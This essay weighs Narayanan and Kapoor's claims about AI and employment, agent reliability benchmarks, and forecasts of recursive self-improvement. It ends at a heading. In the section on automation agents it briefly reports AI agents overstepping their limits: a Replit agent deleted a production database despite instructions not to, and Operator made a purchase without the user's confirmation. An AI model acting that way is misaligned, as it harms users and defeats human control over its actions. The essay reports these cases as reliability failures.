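A 30% increase in releases is within the model's limit of 1.5. Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code is of little use without extra human work. In a standard production function with their estimates, if output at one stage grows by a factor of x while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. After the five steps from lines of code to releases, the increase would be only about 9%, close to the 10% they observed for autocomplete.

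Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised. Interactive agents have already outperformed its prediction for a tool that only writes code, apparently because they also help with later stages.

A release is also an imperfect measure of output, since it can contain a small correction or a year's work. The study does not measure quality directly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies build for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor see a lot of room for growth. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

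Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared on four large app marketplaces, but that the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for limited attention, whereas businesses still have many processes they could hand over to software.

The trend supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than the current figures do. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the human bottleneck is moving to later stages of production as the tools improve, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the outer layers can be compressed further.

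### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers, in software and elsewhere. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by estimates of how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

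The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups of workers of the same age. Employment fell by 11%, so AI Forecast Ledger's headline, "entry-level employment down 19% in AI-impacted fields", overstates the fall. The gap has been growing, though, from 15% in July 2025. It extends well beyond software, since leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change for them barely affects the total. Companies are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

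A slowdown like the one Crane and Soto found could easily have this result. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and 50 leave each year. Employers must hire 90 people for the occupation to grow by 4%, but only 60 for it to grow by 1%. Hiring falls by a third without any layoffs, and the occupation still grows. If employers prefer experienced candidates, the drop will mostly affect people looking for their first job. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

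Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reported that critics had blamed interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they accounted for each of these. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The researchers found more direct evidence in Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mainly use AI to assist them.

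Three of their own findings weaken the case. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they account for the share of workers with degrees. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

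The relative position of exposed occupations was also changing before ChatGPT. It improved by about 13 points until mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so roughly 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause of the gap. AI seems likely to explain part of it, but how much is very uncertain.

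None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about mass layoffs. They agree that AI affects employment through slower hiring and say that individual engineers' careers may be unstable even if overall demand is healthy. Their model could also explain why beginners might suffer most. American statistics count programmers, who mainly execute, separately from software engineers, who also decide and deliver. The number of programmers has been falling for years. If junior engineers mostly execute, their work resembles that of programmers.

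### Radiologists, translators and lawyers

Narayanan also used three other professions to argue that people keep their jobs as AI improves. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted, in Narayanan's paraphrase, that radiologists would be basically extinct in five years. Narayanan said radiology employment has since grown, though he gave no figure. He added that radiologists use AI enthusiastically. AI Forecast Ledger lists an August 2026 article that similarly found that AI had transformed the job rather than eliminated it.

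Hinton was clearly wrong about the timing. But radiologists need years of training and a licence, and the number of training places limits how many can qualify. A hospital short of radiologists can give them AI and still want to hire more. Radiologists' experience is therefore a poor guide to occupations where employers have plenty of applicants and no legal obligation to have a person do the work.

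Narayanan said AI had almost reached human parity in translation nearly ten years ago, yet translators' employment has remained more or less stable and should stay so for another decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016, according to the language-industry news site Slator, and 78,300 in 2023. O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives the national figure for 2024 as 75,300. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 2% employment growth between 2025 and 2035.

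Narayanan's description is accurate, but the outlook has become much worse. The forecast based on the 2016 figures was 18% growth over ten years. The totals combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech in places like courts and hospitals, so growth in interpreting could hide a decline in translation. Slator reports that nearly a third of those counted in 2023 were self-employed, and that the Bureau's occupational guide did not include their earnings. A freelance translator who has lost half their income could still count as employed.

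Narayanan expects AI to create more work for lawyers because it has made lawsuits much easier to file, but he again gives no employment figures. This is plausible for lawyers who defend against the additional suits, but less clear for those who would have filed them, since some clients will use AI to file without a lawyer. Law firms could also respond to more work as software companies seem to have done, by giving AI to experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

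### Whether stronger models would change the picture

Much of the evidence on software describes work with weaker models than those available when Narayanan spoke. The agent adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study were working in 2025, and Crane and Soto published their estimate in March 2026. Companies also take time to change their hiring after a new model comes out, so employment figures lag behind model capabilities.

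Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate the objection that AI hasn't been good enough for long enough. They reply that AI has already compressed most of the execution layer, so making execution instant and perfect would be only a small further change. They believe the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than AI's capability. Deciding what to build requires knowledge of users, markets and an organisation's priorities, and delivering it requires someone to be accountable. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms, and they want societies to strengthen both.

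They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison supports their claim that people can stay in control, but a building site with a crane needs far fewer people to lift things.

Their argument about accountability also depends partly on how good AI is. They expect people to keep checking code partly because today's AI is so unreliable that shipping its work without full testing could destroy a company. Better models could weaken that reason. Programmers already trust compilers to translate their code into machine instructions and rarely check the result. If they could trust agents as much, one engineer could take responsibility for far more software.

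## Repeated-run tests of agent reliability

The less reliable an agent is, the more of its work people have to check. Narayanan's group at Princeton has tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their capability. In the talk, he asked why people use AI for so much less than it can apparently do. He attributed this partly to slow adoption, but suggested that the people deploying AI may also know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't.

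In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. This experiment is the basis for Narayanan's statement that capability increased sharply over about 24 months while reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points". The paper also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

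### Two agents with 70% accuracy

Narayanan explained that an agent with 70% accuracy could be consistent or erratic. A consistent agent might solve the same seven of every ten tasks each time and always fail the other three, so a company could give it those seven and leave the rest to people. An erratic agent might have a 70% chance of success on every task, which Narayanan called "pretty useless" for deployment because any attempt could fail. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same score.

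Repeated runs can distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated p, the share of runs that succeeded. A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if they split evenly. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The steady agent has p = 1 on seven tasks and p = 0 on three, so it scores 1. The erratic agent has p = 0.7 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16.

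The erratic agent would score 0.16 only over a very large number of runs. Over five runs it would average about 0.33, because some tasks would give the same result every time by luck, so the published consistency scores are somewhat too high. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low by giving zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five now scores 0.36.

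The two agents also differ in how often they succeed several times in a row. The steady agent completes 70% of tasks five times in a row, while the erratic agent does so for only 17% (0.7⁵). Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his group had looked into made this distinction. That is too strong, because τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in his group's study, introduced a measure of repeated success, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page describes.

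### How the experiment worked

The group used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a booking, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

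The group then changed the conditions. They used GPT-4o to reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of the agents' tool calls. In another set of runs, they renamed data fields and changed the date format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

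| Dimension | What it covers | How the group scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | Average of the scores for outcomes, sequences of actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
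| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

Calibration, one of the two parts of predictability, measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The group sorted tasks into bins by confidence and calculated 1 − Σ (n/N)|y − c|, where n is the number of tasks in a bin, N is the total number of tasks, y is the bin's success rate and c is its average confidence. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 55% of them scores 0.65.

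An agent that has 70% accuracy and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone find its mistakes. Discrimination is a separate measure, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability, and robustness. The group left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters, for example in an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time and otherwise behaves safely.

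### What improved and what did not

Calibration and safety improved noticeably over the two years, while consistency and discrimination improved little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most of this pattern shows in the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about four months apart. Their GAIA scores are on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and their τ-bench scores are on *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

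| Score | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled, while outcome consistency hardly changed and discrimination got slightly worse. Robustness accounted for about four fifths of the seven-point rise in overall reliability. Princeton University describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors. That description fits the two models' consistency figures better than their overall scores.

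Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but the order varied from run to run. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a problem in more ways. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, but their most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

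### How much to read into the overall score

A gain of five or ten points in the overall score is not comparable to a rise of the same size in accuracy. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency, which makes up a third of the overall score, so its weight is one ninth. Turning the erratic 70% agent into the steady one would add only 0.84 / 9, or about nine points, if nothing else changed. The gain that Narayanan qualified with "only" could therefore be the difference between an agent that is useless for automation and one that is ready for it. The separate scores show no such leap in consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so they support his claim better than the overall score does.

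An agent that fails consistently can also get a high consistency score. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. Some of the apparent lack of progress since 2024 could therefore be because models that almost always failed now sometimes succeed, which is an improvement for anyone who checks the results. This problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, because their GAIA accuracies are similarly far from 50%, which gives them similar minimum scores.

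Most models scored close to 1 for coping with faults and changed formats, which leaves little room for improvement in a third of the overall score. These tests seem to have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error. With a 20% initial failure rate, only about 2% of calls would end in an error (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent making ten calls per task would see no errors on about 80% of tasks.

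*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reported very different results from a harsher test. It compared clean tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings, in 202,290 runs of 16 models. The five models that did best on the clean tasks succeeded 92.9% of the time on those tasks and 46.3% on the versions with hazards. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes include only some of those agents meet in practice.

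Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of work, and on τ-bench each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The group also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the choice of scaffold can matter a lot. On its own leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, the group reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on a different benchmark when the group switched to a scaffold based on Claude Code. GPT-4o's judgements of safety may contain errors.

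To an engineer, "reliability" means the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that nobody has yet established these for AI agents, and offer their scores as a working measure until someone does. A score of 0.87, the highest on the tracker, does not mean that the agent works 87% of the time.

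### Models released since the study

The tracker still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026, but other researchers have tested newer models with repeated runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

| Model | Success in a single run | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

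The single-run rate rose by 12 points, and the chance of 20 successes in a row quadrupled. An erratic agent with a 58.3% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the steady agent in Narayanan's example. Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher chance of 20 straight successes, at 47.5%. The best models have recently become much more consistent, at least on tasks like these. The talk's summary of the previous two years gave no reason to expect this improvement.

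The improvement is uneven. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model tested, but its chance of 20 successes in a row was only 17.6%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. On the same 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the model.

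Agents show a similar spread on difficult programming tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), published in November, gave agents unfamiliar code and expert-written tasks, with five runs per task. It reports that GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only 9. Claude Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but GPT-6 Astra would be better when the only attempt has to be right.

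### Whether enough capability makes agents reliable

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy, though they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent, and could be well calibrated by always claiming full confidence. They consider this case irrelevant in practice because models are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

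The harder benchmarks are a weak reply to the objection when it comes to jobs. A clerk's invoices don't get harder when someone publishes a new test, so an improving agent can approach perfect accuracy on a fixed set of tasks. The objection also gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. By the formula above, even a very erratic agent has an outcome consistency of at least 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

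An agent that is accurate on a clean test may still be much less accurate at work. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, models that solved more than 90% of the clean tasks failed about half of the versions with hazards. On most of the lost tasks, the agent failed all four attempts, which the study counts as a loss of capability rather than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues would count the same drop as poor robustness. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the problem, which a company would need to solve either way.

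Capability forecasts can also give a misleading picture of reliability. They often use a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. An agent with a ten-hour horizon and the same risk of failure in every minute of a task would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. Other patterns of risk would give a different task length, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs can identify the pattern but time-horizon curves cannot.

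Kimi-K3's results show that a model that can solve a task may not solve it every time, and GPT-6 Astra's results show that capability and consistency can improve together within months. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra became more consistent because it is more capable or because OpenAI trained it for consistency. Either explanation undermines a forecast that reliability will keep rising slowly.

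### Automation agents and collaboration agents

Narayanan's inference from reliability to jobs depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Someone using a collaboration agent can reject its suggestions, but an automation agent's output takes effect directly. He said companies often treat the two as the same product and make an automation agent by running an ordinary agent without a user. He thinks this is a mistake, because someone refining a short story wants varied suggestions, while someone processing refunds wants the same decision every time. He wants developers to build different scaffolds for the two kinds of agent and even train their models differently.

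An agent must be more reliable to work unchecked when its failures cost more. Suppose checking a result costs $5 and always catches a failure. If an unnoticed failure costs $20, a company can save money by leaving even a 90% successful agent unchecked, since the expected loss is $2 per task. If a failure costs $100,000, skipping the check saves money only if the agent fails less than once in 20,000 tasks. To be 95% sure that it meets this standard, a company would need about 60,000 test runs without a failure. Five or even twenty runs per task can reveal that an agent is unreliable, but they can't show that it is reliable enough for work like this.

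Narayanan concluded from this contrast that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations and being automated. A coding agent can work on a bank's software if an engineer reviews the changes. A general agent can sort newsletters unsupervised because its mistakes do little harm. A system that does high-stakes work without supervision should be built for that one purpose, as traditional payroll software is.

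Several deployments fit this rule, though the experiment did not test it because it involved no companies or human reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both were general-purpose agents acting on their own where mistakes mattered. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

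Pan and colleagues point out that nobody has published how many times agents like the ones in these stories did the same work without trouble. The cases therefore show that combining all three properties is risky, but not how risky. They also show that companies do combine them, so "can have" in the rule is best read as "can have safely".

Human review can also miss errors. Pan and colleagues describe a report that Deloitte Australia delivered to the government with references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court, all apparently AI-generated. Collaboration makes an unreliable agent safe only if the person checks its work carefully, and it may be harder to stay attentive as the agent becomes more accurate.

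Companies can also get around the rule by narrowing the task. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted information from technical datasheets within a fixed procedure. They passed all 25 checks in every repeat. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, passed 23, 19 and then 15, but most of its errors disappeared when the researchers switched off its reasoning mode, which had clashed with the software running it. This test is too small to establish reliability for high-stakes work, but it suggests a company can make a general-purpose model dependable at one job by restricting what it does.

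*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial companies test agents with measures like those of Rabanser and colleagues, report each score separately and set minimum acceptable scores before testing begins. Separate minimums avoid the main weakness of the overall score, which is that good robustness can make up for poor consistency.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, the group suggested slow progress in reliability as a possible reason for AI's gradual economic effects but called the findings tentative. The rule helps explain why companies have mostly used AI alongside workers so far. Narayanan presents it as temporary and hopes that reliability will improve. Even while the rule holds, it protects jobs less than it might seem to, because many jobs include routine tasks that a company could hand to a narrow system, and better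 discrimination could let reviewers concentrate on the doubtful results.

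## Whether self-improving AI would end human work: the argument and the opposing forecasts

The idea that AI could improve itself beyond human reach dates back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that this machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) links today's claims about RSI to Good's argument.

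If Good was right, a framework based on electricity and bank tellers could fail within a year or two. Narayanan called it "a little bit silly" to treat AGI and superintelligence as near-automatic results of RSI. He compared the field to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for the whole group of islands until they get close enough to need a name for each. He names a different obstacle for each of his four dimensions of progress:

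| Dimension | Meaning | What he expects | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its own successor | Achievable in the laboratory, with gains mostly in qualities like speed | Nobody can test creativity or judgement automatically |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across a range of cognitive abilities | Still a very long way off | Creativity, among many others |
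| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a range of economically valuable tasks | Today's models are enough, but the effects will take decades | Reliability, integration, professional know-how and regulation |
| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds people in nearly every domain | People using AI can stay ahead for the foreseeable future | Limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials |

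### How much research RSI would automate

In its most modest form, RSI could mean that a language model suggests hundreds of small changes to a model's design, software tests them all, and the company keeps whatever works. Narayanan called this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training a model, and programs have tuned them automatically for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of every AI researcher in the world, hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas help improve AI systems.

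Companies usually mean something in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this is neither achieved nor inevitable. The definition doesn't specify how much better the successor must be. A model that repeated its predecessor's training with more computing power and a few adjustments would arguably qualify.

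The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sets a more demanding test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" when a company would rather have a team consisting only of AI than a team of the world's best human researchers working without any AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed how much of the company's research was done by AI. Some readers took the figures as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied in a note that people were confusing six things: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. A researcher who asks an agent to run an experiment and then checks the result has delegated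 a task. The process is automated only if nobody has to check the result or decide what to try next.

Narayanan expects people to keep a role even if AI does every task that anyone can specify. They would do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, so parts of research would still move at a human pace. This is plausible, but it sets only a loose limit on speed. If the work between tasks takes 1% of a project's time today, making everything else instant would speed up research a hundredfold.

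His note also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the companies that rely most on AI for research.

### Whether one development makes the others more likely

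Narayanan's claim that none of the four implies another is easy to accept because implication allows no exceptions. But one could still make another much more likely, as smoking does with lung cancer. If superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving within ten years without RSI and a 50% chance with it, anyone planning a career would want to know that RSI had happened, even though RSI would not imply superintelligence.

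One kind of progress could speed up another in several ways. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. An AI that learned on the job as people do could also pick up the professional know-how that Narayanan lists as an economic obstacle. Better models would probably also help with reliability, but they would not change a licensing law.

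Narayanan's best reason to doubt such a chain reaction is that an automated loop keeps the changes that score well on a test, so it should mainly improve qualities that are easy to test, such as speed and efficiency. The autumn's mathematical proofs bear directly on the subject of creativity, but nobody has a clear test for it. If he is right, early RSI would produce models that are much faster and cheaper but not much more humanlike. Cheaper models could still affect jobs, because a company could afford to run many more agents for longer.

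Narayanan also denies that AI's economic effects depend on any one breakthrough. He and Kapoor had already published *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up to their original essay. In the keynote he rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which some people use to argue that the first country to reach a certain capability will collect the economic rewards. He thinks the rewards depend on many later decisions by the people who use AI.

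This is convincing for the economy as a whole, but individual uses can have thresholds. An agent that makes one serious mistake in 50 tasks may be useless for processing insurance claims, but worth adopting at once if the rate falls to one in 5,000. If different uses cross their thresholds in different years, the total effect will look gradual. But a general improvement in reliability could push many of them across together, which employers would experience as something like a milestone.

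### Clinical trials, weather and other limits

In response to the common claim that superintelligence will cure cancer and other diseases, Narayanan said that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and which computation cannot replace. If discovering a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten, instant discovery would only shorten the wait from fifteen years to ten.

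AI could still greatly increase the number of cures. If better design raised the share of drugs entering trials that work from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments. The trials may also get faster. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a bottleneck outside the laboratory need not be permanent. In November they wrote that identifying such a bottleneck is only the "starting point of analysis", and that people should then ask whether computer simulation could do some of the testing and how regulators might change.

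The limit on weather forecasting is firmer. Narayanan said that no superintelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, measuring today's weather k times more precisely extends a useful forecast by d × log₂(k) days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about 20 days. Extending the forecast by a year would take measurements roughly 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

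Narayanan believes that a "surprising number" of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit on them. Two examples aren't enough to show how many such tasks there are, and people have been wrong about where the limits lie. In mathematics, for example, people were evidently far from the limit. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

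Even a real limit does little to protect jobs. A ten-year trial delays a cure, but it doesn't require a human chemist to design the drug. If a forecaster and an AI system both predict the weather as well as anyone can, an employer will choose the cheaper one. The limit would also prevent a person working with AI from doing better than AI alone, which is a problem for Narayanan because his other argument depends on that advantage.

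### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan claims that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit people's performance in the vast majority of tasks. He said someone from the ancient past would find today's people superintelligent, although human brains have not improved. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He described a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and thinks people can win it.

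Earlier tools, such as telescopes, needed a person to operate them. An AI agent can work without its user, so involving a person makes sense only if they add enough to justify the delay. If an agent finishes a step in one minute and the person takes an hour to understand it, the pair takes about sixty times as long as the agent alone. That delay may be worthwhile for a decision that could bankrupt the company, but not for most of the thousands of smaller decisions in a large project.

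Biology prevents people from learning quickly or copying themselves. In a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed as his credentials that he was a human being, that there was one of him, and that his experience had taken almost 40 years to build (Clark, 2026, published in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*). A company, by contrast, can run as many copies of an experienced AI agent as it can afford.

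Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom Narayanan cited in support of using more precise terms, has proposed "minimum viable superintelligence" for AI of this kind. Pariser (2026) reported her talk on the idea at a conference in October in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. Such a system would handle text, images and sound, work independently for long periods, keep learning and delegate to copies of itself, though it might remain worse than people at braiding a child's hair. Toner thought it could arrive in perhaps five to ten years without any extraordinary breakthrough. That would leave much less time to adapt than the decades Narayanan expects.

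Narayanan's wording suggests that winning the race depends partly on rules. He said people can "ensure" they win, rather than allow AI to act alone in ways that threaten human control. If AI alone eventually performs better, people could stay in charge only by restricting where it may act alone.

### Why some forecasters expect an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project's November forecast directly challenges Narayanan's timetable. All its authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such AI could automate all white-collar work. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

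Their main new evidence came from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

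This evidence is harder for Narayanan to dismiss than a count of lines of code, because it measures how quickly the models got better. But much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work, as Lorica points out.

Lifland and colleagues translated the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which matches applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). This result depends heavily on the estimated overall acceleration, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold (1.4^0.8).

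The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
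| Extend how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on recent figures from Anthropic, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. If the acceleration in those figures turned out to be temporary or mismeasured, several of the forecast dates would change together.

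Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR said much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio noted that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. The company had an obvious interest in appearing to be ahead, but METR published the range and described the redactions, which counts in METR's favour.

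### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

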